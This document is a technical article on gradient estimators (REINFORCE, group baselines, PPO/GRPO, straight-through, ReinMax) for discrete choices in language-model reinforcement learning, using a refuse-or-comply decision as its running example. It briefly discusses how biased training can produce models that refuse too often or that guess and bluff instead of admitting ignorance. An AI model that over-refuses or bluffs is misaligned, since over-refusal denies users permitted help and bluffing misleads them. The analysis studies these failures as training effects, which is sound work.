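# Biased gradient estimates for discrete choices and how they shape what models learn

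## Discrete choices and what a biased gradient is

Training a machine-learning model usually means following a gradient, which lists, for each adjustable parameter, how fast a score would change if that parameter changed slightly. The training program repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that raises the score. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works backward through the model's calculation with the chain rule, so it needs each step of the calculation to be smooth. Generating text is not smooth, because at every step the program picks one word or word fragment and drops the rest. Engineers therefore use an estimate in place of the true gradient. Some common estimates are biased, meaning that they are wrong on average, however many samples go into them. A systematic error in the gradient could train a systematic habit into a model, such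 as refusing too often or calling a search tool for no reason.

### How a refusal or a tool call comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other short strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a separate routine, the decoder, picks one token, often using a pseudo-random number. The program appends that token to the text and begins the next step.

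Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, meaning a probability distribution over its possible choices given what it has read so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). If the first three tokens of an apology have probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95, the model opens with those three tokens about 17 percent of the time.

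This procedure produces a refusal token by token, like any other text, though much seems to depend on the first token. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, recorded only the first-token probabilities on about 3,000 chats and trained a simple classifier to sort the chats into refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. Its accuracy was between 97 and 99.8 percent across seven models. They labeled the chats by the kind of prompt, not by what each model wrote, so some of that accuracy may come from detecting harmful prompts. But a harmless request for a cake recipe also moved toward the refusal group when an instruction forbade the recipe, which suggests that the first-token probabilities do reflect the decision to refuse.

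A trainer can also make the choice explicit. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a model to begin each answer with a special token for either refusing or responding. The user can then adjust how often the model refuses by setting a threshold, and the software emits the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds that threshold. A refusal usually follows the token but is not guaranteed.

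Tool calls have the same structure. A tool is an outside program, such as a web search or a database, that the model cannot run itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, other software runs the tool, and the result goes back into the conversation. *ParaVT* (2026), a paper on tool use in video models, notes that the tag that opens such a request is a single vocabulary entry in the Qwen3-VL model. Whether the model searches or answers from memory can therefore depend on the draw of a single token.

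Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number that a grader gives to the response. The grader may be a person, a second model or a program that checks the answer, and it typically scores only the finished text. Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over all the responses the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability.

### One decision in numbers

Strip all this down to a single choice. Let 1 mean refuse and 0 mean comply. One parameter, θ, sets the probability of refusing through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 as θ increases. Let f(1) be the reward for refusing and f(0) the reward for complying. Expected reward is then

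J(θ) = p f(1) + (1 − p) f(0).

The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the exact gradient is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(f(1) − f(0)).

The difference in rewards determines the gradient's sign, and the factor p(1 − p) scales its size. This factor peaks at 0.25 when the two options are equally likely and falls to about 0.01 when the model refuses one time in a hundred. A model that almost never refuses will therefore be slow to learn to refuse, even with an exact gradient.

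Suppose the model should refuse the request, with f(1) = 1 and f(0) = 0, and θ = −1.386, so p = 0.2. The expected reward is 0.2, and the exact gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16.

To make the choice, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if u is below p. If u = 0.57, the model complies and earns nothing. Raising θ by 0.01 raises p to 0.2016, which is still below 0.57, so the reply and the reward don't change. The same is true for any draw that isn't right at the threshold. Backpropagation through the sampled choice therefore gives a gradient of zero on every sample, so the average is also zero, while the true gradient is 0.16.

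The missing 0.16 comes from the roughly 16 in 10,000 draws that land between 0.2000 and 0.2016. The nudge of 0.01 flips those replies from complying to refusing, and each flip raises the reward by one point. Dividing 16/10,000 by 0.01 gives 0.16. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025) describe the general case for a simulated coin in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*. A tiny nudge leaves almost every run unchanged, but it changes the outcome by a full step in a share of runs proportional to the nudge. Differentiating run by run misses these flips. An engineer could count them by rerunning the model with each parameter nudged up and then down, but that takes two evaluations per parameter, and large language models have billions of parameters.

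### Bias and variance

A gradient estimator is a rule that turns sampled choices and their rewards into an estimate of the gradient. Its bias is the difference between its average estimate and the true gradient of the stated objective. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Naive backpropagation through the coin gives the same estimate every time, so it has zero variance, but its bias is −0.16.

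Averaging over a batch of B independent samples divides the variance by B and does nothing to the bias. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write the mean squared error of the batch estimate as

error = (bias)² + V/B,

where V is the variance of a single sample's estimate.

A biased estimator can be more accurate than an unbiased one. A common rule in language-model training draws several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and weights the update by the differences. Because that average includes the response's own reward, the gradient estimate is too small. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives its expected value as (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, where G is the size of the group. With two responses the factor is one half, so in the running example the estimates average 0.08. Doubling them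 removes the bias but quadruples the variance, from 0.0136 per pair to 0.0544. By the error formula, the biased rule is more accurate for batches of up to six pairs, and the unbiased one is more accurate from seven pairs on.

This bias does little harm because it only rescales the gradient. Han and Hu point out that it can be absorbed into the learning rate, the step size that someone has to choose anyway. When a model has many parameters, other biases can change the gradient's direction as well as its length. Wei and colleagues measure the change in direction by c, the cosine of the angle between the estimator's average and the true gradient. They approximate the expected cosine for a batch of size B as c/√(1 + ν/B), where ν is the variance relative to the squared length of the average estimate. Larger batches reduce ν/B, but they can't raise the expected cosine above c.

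They tested the trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO trains a second network to predict rewards, which reduces noise but adds some bias from the predictor's errors. GRPO has no predictor and instead compares responses to the same prompt. PPO generally did better at small batch sizes. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on its predictor once batches reached about a thousand responses, but it only matched the variants that relied on it less. The pattern in language models was similar to that in the paper's simple control tasks, though the formula fits language models more loosely because the optimizer and the reuse of older samples both weaken the link between the gradient's direction and progress.

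### Three causes of a bad decision

Bias is only one of the reasons why a model might end up refusing when it should comply, or the reverse.

The reward may score the wrong thing. Suppose the prompt is a question the model cannot answer reliably, so that refusing means admitting ignorance. A grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else sets f(1) = 0. If a guess is right a quarter of the time, f(0) = 0.25, and at p = 0.2 the exact gradient is 0.16 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.04. Training therefore pushes the model toward guessing, even though the gradient is exact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) criticizes right-or-wrong grading for rewarding guessing and bluffing. Changing the reward to give 0.3 for admitting ignorance makes the gradient in the example positive, at 0.008. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports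 that tuning such a reward gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

Or the trainer may have drawn too few samples. Suppose that refusing always earns 0.5, while complying earns 1 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the rest. Complying is better on average, and the exact gradient at p = 0.2 is −0.016. But if the batch contains only three compliant replies, there is a 35 percent chance that at most one of them succeeds, which makes refusing look better. With 101 compliant replies, the chance of that mistake drops to about 2 percent. These errors go in both directions and tend to cancel over a long run, but an unlucky early batch can push p so far that the better option is rarely sampled again.

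More samples make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct an estimator that is wrong on average. Suppose the rewards stay the same and the number of samples is unlimited, but the training program discards half of the successful compliant replies because they exceed a length limit. The discarded replies add nothing to the total, so complying appears to earn 0.3. The estimate converges to 0.16 × (0.5 − 0.3) = +0.032, while the true gradient is −0.016, so training increases refusals.

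Whether a gradient estimate is biased depends on the objective. This program's length filter makes the estimate biased if the objective is expected reward under the grader that the trainers chose, but not if the reward scores overlong replies at zero. Han and Hu describe a real case, a popular correction for samples that come from a slightly different policy. The correction reweights the samples token by token, which gives an unbiased gradient estimate for a substitute objective. The gradient of that objective generally differs from the gradient of expected reward, so the correction is also biased if the objective is expected reward under the trainers' grader.

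With only two options, we can find out why a decision comes out badly by computing the exact gradient and training on it. If the decision is still bad, the cause is the reward or the limits of what the model can represent, which don't show up with a single θ. If the decision is good, the error came from the sampled estimator, and we can train with that estimator again at a larger batch size to see whether the error shrinks, as noise would, or remains because of bias.

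### Why trainers cannot add up every option

That test depends on being able to compute the exact gradient. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, write it as a sum over all the options of each option's reward times the derivative of its probability. Computing the sum requires the reward of every option, including those the model did not pick. A choice between refusing and complying requires two rewards. Choosing a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 requires 50,000 rewards, which takes a lot of computation but is conceivable. For a passage of 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, Hydari and Iqbal count up to 50,000^20 possible sequences, or about 9.5 × 10^93.

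Even the binary example is slightly simplified. "Refuse" covers every possible wording of a refusal, some curt and some helpful, and a grader may score them differently. In a real model, f(1) is an average over these wordings and changes with the parameters. A special refusal token like the one Jain and colleagues use makes the opening choice truly binary, but the reward still depends on the text that follows. Trainers therefore sample, using three families of estimator instead of computing the full sum.

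Score-function methods, starting with REINFORCE, sample a response and multiply the gradient of its log-probability by its reward. Straight-through estimators make a hard choice in the forward pass and treat it as smooth in the backward pass. Continuous relaxations replace the choice with a weighted mixture of the options, and the Gumbel-softmax is the standard random version.

Liu and colleagues describe REINFORCE as unbiased but often far too noisy, and the straight-through rule and its Gumbel variant as clearly biased. Straight-through rules and relaxations also need a differentiable reward, which a human rater or a pass-or-fail software test does not provide. Reinforcement training of language models therefore mostly starts from the score-function family, where the bias comes from changes that engineers make to reduce the noise.

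## Score-function methods

A small change in θ almost never changes which option the program draws, but it smoothly changes the probability of every option. Score-function methods therefore differentiate the probabilities. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the best-known version REINFORCE, which stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In current terms, the update is the product of a learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the gradient of the log-probability.

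### Deriving the estimator

Write π(y) for the probability of response y under the policy and R(y) for its reward. Expected reward is a sum over all possible responses:

J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y).

The reward of a given response does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient:

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y).

Sampling from the policy does not estimate this sum yet, because the terms are not weighted by how often each response occurs. The chain rule supplies the weights. The gradient of log π(y) is ∇π(y)/π(y), so ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and

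∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y).

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so a trainer can estimate the gradient by sampling a response and multiplying its reward by ∇log π(y). The expected value of this estimate equals the true gradient, so the estimate is unbiased. The proof doesn't involve differentiating R, so the reward can come from any grader, but the samples must come from the current policy.

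Score-function methods are named after ∇log π(y), which statisticians call the score. For text, log π(y) is a sum over tokens, so the same reward multiplies every token's term. If a refusal earns a reward of 1, the token that made the response a refusal gets the same multiplier as the closing period. Williams observed that this spreads credit or blame uniformly over all the steps, and reported that learning in this setting was especially slow.

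In the binary example, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is y − p, where y is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. At p = 0.2, the derivative is 0.8 after a refusal and −0.2 after a compliant reply. Refusing earns a reward of 1 and complying earns 0, so the estimate is 0.8 in 20 percent of draws and 0 in the rest. The average is 0.16, which matches the exact gradient, but the standard deviation is 0.32, twice as large as the gradient.

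### Why a baseline adds no bias

To reduce this noise, trainers subtract a baseline b from the reward. This changes the average estimate by −b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), which equals −b Σ ∇π(y). The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and the average estimate stays the same. Williams's original theorem covers this case, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the proof in one line.

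| Baseline | Estimate after refusing (20% of draws) | Estimate after complying (80%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1024 |
| 0.2, the expected reward | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.0576 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

Without a baseline, a compliant reply that earns zero reward produces no update. With a baseline of 0.2, the same reply counts as below average, so the update moves the model toward refusing. A baseline of 0.8 removes the noise, but finding it requires knowing both rewards and p, which are enough to compute the gradient directly.

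The proof takes b outside the sum, which is valid only if b does not depend on the sampled response. If each response's own reward were used as its baseline, R − b would always be zero and the model would never learn. When a baseline depends on the sample, the trainer must add the baseline's average contribution back, as Pervez (2018) explains in *A Fourier View of REINFORCE*.

### Baselines from a group of responses

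With language models it is easy to draw several responses to one prompt, and the responses can serve as baselines for each other. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied the leave-one-out baseline, which they credit to Kool and colleagues (2019), to training on human preferences. For each of G responses, the baseline is the average reward of the other G − 1. Since the responses are independent draws, the estimator remains unbiased. Dong, Mnih and Tucker, in *Coupled Gradient Estimators for Discrete Latent Variables*, write out the case of two responses:

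½ (R₁ − R₂)(∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)).

In the running example, this is zero when both responses make the same choice and 0.5 when they differ. They differ in 32 percent of pairs, so the average is again 0.16.

With G responses per group, the group-mean baseline shrinks the expected gradient to (G − 1)/G of its true size because each response's own reward is part of the average. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) shows that the other responses' rewards in the baseline have no effect on the expected gradient, but the response's own reward, which has weight 1/G, cancels that fraction of it. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) shows that each response's group-mean advantage is always (G − 1)/G times its leave-one-out advantage. A larger learning rate therefore compensates exactly, but only if all groups are the same size. If a batch mixed groups of two with groups of eight, the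 factors would be 0.5 and 0.875, and prompts with smaller groups would count for less.

The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *ViRA* (2026) sets the three rules side by side. Here they are for four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0:

| Rule | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 1 | −0.33 |
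| Group mean (Dr. GRPO) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Group mean divided by spread (GRPO) | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Within this one group, the division only rescales the numbers. Across groups, the scaling factor varies with the sampled rewards, including the response's own, so no single learning rate can undo the rescaling.

### The PPO and GRPO objectives

Both methods reuse samples. A frozen copy of the policy, π_old, generates a batch, and the trainer then takes several gradient steps on it. PPO maximizes, for each token t,

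min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ),

where ρ_t is the probability ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The advantage A_t comes partly from PPO's reward-predicting network, the critic.

GRPO, which Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, traces to the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, drops the critic. In its usual token-by-token form, the objective for a group of G responses is

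(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min( ρ_it A_i , clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation), and |y_i| the number of tokens in response i.

On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and its gradient is ∇log π, so the ratios and clipping have no effect. Without the KL penalty and the division by spread and by length, this step would be REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) uses a similar loss, with a leave-one-out baseline and a plain sum over tokens.

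The two divisions change how much weight each response and each prompt receives. From the second step on, the ratios correct for the difference between the current policy and the one that produced the samples, though token-by-token ratios do so only partly. Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1 + ε, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1 − ε. The KL penalty is part of the objective, so adding it does not by itself bias the estimator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that many recipes for training reasoning models turn off the KL penalty.

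The bias from PPO's critic depends on a setting called λ, which controls how much the advantage relies on the critic's predictions. At λ = 1, the advantage uses the reward actually received, and the critic serves only as a baseline. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, reward rose with each increase, so the least biased setting did best. They also found that PPO's clipping was active less than 5 percent of the time and that removing it made no meaningful difference. In their comparisons, REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate.

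They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradient noise is modest and accepting bias to reduce it gains little. This is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' finding that PPO generally does better at small batch sizes. However, they studied preference training, while Wei and colleagues studied mostly control problems, and the best trade-off between bias and variance probably depends on how noisy the task is.

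### Early commitment

An unbiased gradient estimator can still lead a policy to settle on whichever action it happened to sample first. Suppose a policy refuses with probability 0.2, refusing earns 1, complying earns 0.5, and there is no baseline. A refusal gives a gradient estimate of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. A compliant reply gives 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, which makes refusing less likely even though it earns more. The expected estimate is 0.08, which equals the true gradient, but on average four out of five updates go in the wrong direction.

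This happens because both rewards are positive. Each update makes the sampled option more likely and the others less likely, whatever their rewards, because probabilities must sum to 1. The errors also compound, since each compliant reply makes the next one more likely. With a learning rate of 1 and one sample per update, the chance that the first ten replies all comply is 20 percent, compared with 11 percent if p stayed fixed. After ten compliant replies, p has fallen to 0.11.

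Subtracting the expected reward, 0.6, changes the estimates to 0.32 after a refusal and 0.02 after a compliant reply, so both now point toward refusing. Williams noted that any baseline between the two rewards has this effect.

He also believed that, without a baseline, the policy had some chance of settling permanently on the worse option. Later proofs contradict this for plain REINFORCE on a softmax policy. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that it converges to the best option with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, even without a baseline, provided that each option has its own parameter and no two options have the same average reward. The updates shrink as the policy becomes certain, so even if the program kept drawing the same option, the probability of the others would fall no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, which is slow enough that another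 option is eventually drawn.

Convergence can take a long time. In the example, p would be about 1 in 500 after a thousand compliant replies in a row. The guarantee also assumes separate parameters. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends it to linear models under conditions on their features, but those models are still very different from language models.

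In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested whether baselines affect learning other than through variance. They compared baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value, which give equal variance because variance is a quadratic function of the baseline. Their problem had three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy chose the worthless option 88 percent of the time and the best one 0.6 percent of the time. With the baseline lowered by 0.5, runs quickly became nearly deterministic, and some settled on the 0.7 option. All 15 runs reached the best option when the baseline was raised by 0.5, though more slowly. Most sampled choices earn more than a low baseline, so the updates make the policy more likely to repeat them, which Chung and colleagues call committal behavior. They call the behavior under a high baseline non-committal, because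 most sampled choices earn less than the baseline and the updates shift the policy toward other options.

These runs used natural policy gradient, which rescales each update by how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. The rescaling removes the automatic slowdown near certainty, so a policy really can get stuck. With two options worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5 and 22 percent of runs ended on the worse option, depending on the step size. Chung and colleagues also prove that this method can get stuck with the minimum-variance baseline in a three-option problem where it always succeeds with a noisier one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion, that the usual baseline helps natural policy gradient mainly by making updates less aggressive, since the variance is unbounded with or without it.

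The effect is weaker for ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to language-model training. Chung and colleagues prove that with two options, policy gradient converges to the better one whatever the baseline. In their three-option tests, though, some runs with a low baseline had not found the best option when training ended. In a maze of four rooms, shifting the baseline made little difference until they scaled the shifts to the size of the updates. The higher baseline then kept the policy more varied but lowered its reward.

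Group baselines avoid the crudest form of the problem in language models because they subtract something close to the average reward. But they give no information about a choice that was not sampled. If a model refuses one time in a hundred, a group of eight responses contains a refusal only about 8 percent of the time.

### A bias that helps a policy change its mind

Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, designed a biased estimator for policies that give nearly all their probability to a poor option. Each option has its own score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After sampling an option, REINFORCE adds (R − b)(1 − π) to its score and subtracts (R − b)π from each of the others, where R is the reward, b is the baseline and π is the probability of the option whose score is changing. If the sampled option has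 a probability of 0.99, its score moves by only a hundredth of R − b. The alternate estimator adds the full R − b to the sampled option's score and leaves the other scores unchanged.

If b equals the expected reward exactly, the two estimators have the same average. Otherwise REINFORCE remains unbiased and the alternate estimator does not. Its bias for each option is

−(b − expected reward) × π.

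A baseline that is too high lowers every option's score, especially that of the most likely option, which makes the policy more uniform. If the baseline is too low, the most likely option's score increases the most.

Suppose a model refuses 1 percent of the time, and refusing is worth 1 while complying is worth 0.5. The exact gradient raises the refusal score relative to the compliance score by 0.0099 per unit of learning rate. With a baseline of 1.5, the alternate estimator raises it by 0.985 on average, about a hundred times as much. With a baseline of −0.5, it lowers it by 0.975 on average, which is the wrong direction. Larger batches would not change either average.

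A baseline that stayed too high would also keep the policy from settling on one option. For options worth 1, 2 and 3 and a baseline fixed at 4, Garg and colleagues' formula gives resting probabilities of 18, 27 and 55 percent. In practice they use a running average of rewards as the baseline, so the bias fades as the average becomes accurate.

Noise in the rewards is a second way for the model to escape near certainty. When the model is almost certain of one option, REINFORCE's updates shrink nearly to zero, including the part caused by noise. The alternate estimator doesn't shrink the noise, so the scores drift randomly until another option is sampled.

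Garg and colleagues first tested the alternate estimator on three options worth 0, 0 and 1, with noisy rewards and a policy that initially chose a worthless option more than 99.9 percent of the time. After 1,000 steps, neither REINFORCE nor training on the exact gradient had improved the policy, but the alternate estimator had produced a good one. From a uniform starting policy, all the methods did about equally well. Without reward noise, no method escaped the bad start. In a further test, an initial baseline of +4 helped the alternate estimator greatly, while one of −4 made it worse than REINFORCE even from a uniform start.

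They then tried tasks that change midway. In MountainCar, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill, they swapped the left and right controls halfway through training. The critic still predicted the old, better results, so the baseline was too high, and the policy became more random just when it needed to explore. The alternate estimator recovered, but REINFORCE-style updates with the settings that had worked best before the swap did not. The alternate estimator helped less on a second control task, Acrobot, and with neural networks. An entropy bonus, the usual way to encourage exploration, did not appear to help the standard estimator.

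The estimator's mixed results are a reason not to read too much into this. According to Garg (2021), in *Analysis of an Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, the group first hoped that it would reduce variance. Using it this way helped mildly on simple choice problems and did not seem fruitful on larger ones. In the thesis, the alternate estimator also did considerably worse than the standard one on a chain-shaped task, even with a high initial baseline. Garg and colleagues left PPO and other batch methods out of their experiments because the many interacting parts would have made the results hard to interpret.

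## Straight-through estimators

A score-function method gets only the reward from each sample. If the choice is a step inside a neural network and everything after it is smooth, backpropagation can also compute a slope, which is how fast the reward would change if the choice could move a little. Straight-through estimators use this slope, which usually makes them less noisy than REINFORCE, but their bias can be large enough to reverse the direction of training.

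### The rule

With a straight-through estimator, the program samples a discrete choice but computes the gradient as if the probabilities had been passed forward instead. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named the method in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and presented it as a heuristic. In *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026), Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues credit it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Liu and colleagues trace the idea back to the perceptron, a neural network from 1957.

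Bengio and colleagues wanted networks that save computation by skipping the parts an input doesn't need. A smooth gate doesn't help, because running a part with a weight of 0.03 takes as much work as running one with a weight of 1. The program can skip a part only if its gate is exactly 0, so the forward pass needs a hard choice.

The code is short:

output = hard + soft − stop_gradient(soft)

Here "hard" is a list with a 1 for the sampled option and 0s elsewhere, and "soft" is the list of probabilities. The stop_gradient function returns its input unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. In the forward pass the two copies of "soft" cancel, which leaves "hard". In the backward pass only the first copy of "soft" has a gradient.

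For the choice between refusing (x = 1) and complying (x = 0), the method needs a reward f(x) that is a smooth function, with values between 0 and 1 as well as at the two ends. The straight-through estimate is then

f′(x) p(1 − p),

where f′(x) is the slope of the reward at the sampled option. The version that Bengio and colleagues describe leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which changes the size of the estimate but not its sign.

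In the running example, refusing earns 1 and complying earns 0, and the simplest smooth reward with those values is f(x) = x. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so at p = 0.2 the estimate equals the exact gradient, 0.16, on every draw. REINFORCE without a baseline had a standard deviation of 0.32.

### A first-order approximation

With other reward functions the two options have different slopes, and the average estimate is

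p(1 − p) [p f′(1) + (1 − p) f′(0)].

The true gradient is p(1 − p) [f(1) − f(0)]. The straight-through estimator replaces the difference in rewards, f(1) − f(0), with a weighted average of the slopes of f at the two options. Each slope gives an estimate of the difference, found by extending a straight line with that slope from the sampled option to the other one. Numerical analysts call this the forward Euler method. It is accurate to first order, so it is exact if the reward is linear.

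Liu and colleagues prove the same result for any number of options. If I_i is the list that represents option i, and π_i is its probability, then the true gradient is

Σ_i Σ_j π_j [f(I_i) − f(I_j)] ∇π_i.

The average straight-through estimate has f′(I_j) · (I_i − I_j) in place of the bracket. This holds because the part with I_j multiplies the sum of all the ∇π_i, which is zero, so it drops out. This leaves the average slope times the gradient of the probabilities, which is what the code computes.

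Pervez traces the straight-through estimator's bias to a single source, its use of the network's own derivative in place of the exact change in reward from flipping the choice. An estimator that used the exact change would be unbiased. *GradInf* (2026) also splits the method into an exact part and an approximate one.

The reward doesn't have to be linear everywhere. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) derives the straight-through rule as a special case of a more general method, which is exact if the reward is linear across the jumps that a tiny parameter change can cause. For a random count, these jumps can be small. The general method's bias was under 0.5 percent for the cube of a count that averages 100, even though a cube is far from linear over the range of likely counts. In a choice between refusing and complying, however,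 every jump goes all the way from one option to the other.

A quadratic reward, f(x) = a + bx + cx², shows which option the error favors. The true difference in rewards is b + c, and the straight-through average is b + 2cp. The bias is therefore

p(1 − p) × c(2p − 1).

The error favors the more likely option if the curve bends upward (c is positive) and the less likely option if it bends downward. The error is zero when the two options are equally likely.

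### A gradient with the wrong sign

Suppose the reward is f(x) = (x − 0.45)². Refusing earns 0.3025 and complying earns 0.2025, so refusing is better by 0.10, and the true gradient, 0.10 × p(1 − p), always favors it. The slope is 1.1 at refusing and −0.9 at complying, which gives an average straight-through gradient of

p(1 − p)(2p − 0.9).

This is negative whenever p is below 0.45.

| Probability of refusing | True gradient | Average straight-through gradient |
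|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | −0.063 |
| 0.3 | 0.021 | −0.063 |
| 0.45 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.021 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.081 |

At p = 0.3, the estimate is three times too large and has the wrong sign. This happens because the reward is bowl-shaped, with its lowest point at 0.45, so the straight-line approximation at either option slopes down toward the other. A sampled refusal gives an estimate of +0.231, which makes refusing more likely, and a compliant reply gives −0.189, which makes complying more likely. Training therefore usually reinforces whichever option the model already picks more often. The model drifts toward never refusing if p starts below 0.45, and toward always refusing if it starts above.

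A larger batch makes the straight-through estimate more likely to have the wrong sign here, whereas it would help with REINFORCE. At p = 0.3, the sign is wrong 70 percent of the time with a single sample, 85 percent with a batch of ten, and about 99.9 percent with a batch of a hundred. The straight-through rule is also noisier than plain REINFORCE in this case, with a standard deviation of 0.19 per sample compared with 0.12.

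Liu and colleagues used the same function as a loss to minimize in an experiment with 128 independent binary choices. Complying is now the better option, and minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing a reward that bends downward. By the formula above, the average straight-through gradient should push every p toward 0.45 from both sides, so the policy never settles on one option. At p = 0.45, the expected loss is 0.2475 per choice, while the best possible is 0.2025. The straight-through rule did perform poorly in their test, as it did when they replaced the square with the power 1.5 or 3.

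The true gradient depends only on the rewards of the two real options, but the straight-through gradient depends on the curve between them, where no sample ever lands. Gourevitch and colleagues point out that two functions can agree on every real option and still give different straight-through gradients. For example, the straight line 0.2025 + 0.1x gives the same two rewards as the bowl, but the straight-through rule is exact for the line. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) calls the bias especially problematic when the objective is defined only on discrete outputs, since the programmer then has to make up any values in between.

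With two options, the straight-through estimate can't have the wrong sign if the reward rises all the way from the worse option to the better one, because the reward's slope doesn't have the wrong sign at either option. The estimate can still be far too large or too small. With more options, or with parameters shared by many choices, errors in size alone can change the gradient's direction.

*Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) defends the method by arguing that optimization needs a useful direction, not an unbiased gradient. It reports that straight-through gradients worked well across its applications, which are simulations that advance one reaction at a time. The argument fails for the bowl, but it is sound where the direction is useful. That may well be the case in these simulations, because a single reaction usually changes the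 state only a little.

Straight-through gradients have also worked for real yes-or-no decisions. In *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016) used them to train a language model that read text letter by letter and decided at each step whether a segment such as a word had just ended. Without being given the correct boundaries, the model learned ones close to the real ones and set a record at the time on Text8, a standard test of predicting the next character. The paper also introduced slope annealing, which gradually steepens the smooth function in the backward pass to bring it closer to the hard step.

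### Averaging the slopes at both options

The estimator ReinMax, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the slope at one option with the average of the slopes at both:

f(1) − f(0) ≈ ½ [f′(0) + f′(1)].

For the bowl, ReinMax gives ½ (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.10, which is exact. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) explains this by noting that the difference in rewards is the area under the slope curve between 0 and 1. The straight-through rule approximates that area with a rectangle whose height is the slope at one end, while ReinMax uses a trapezoid that joins the slopes at both ends. The slope of a quadratic changes at a constant rate, so the trapezoid matches the area exactly.

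ReinMax samples only one option at a time, so it can't compute both slopes on the same draw. Instead, it weights each sample so that the average is correct. With two options, the estimate is half the slope at the sampled option times the probability of the other option. When the probability of refusal is p = 0.3, a refusal gives ½ × 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.385, and a compliant reply gives ½ × 0.3 × (−0.9) = −0.135. Weighted by how often each reply is sampled, these average to 0.021, the true gradient.

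The drawback of ReinMax is that its estimates are noisier when one option is rare. At p = 0.01, a refusal counts 50 times as much under ReinMax as under the straight-through rule, and the standard deviation is 0.055 instead of 0.002.

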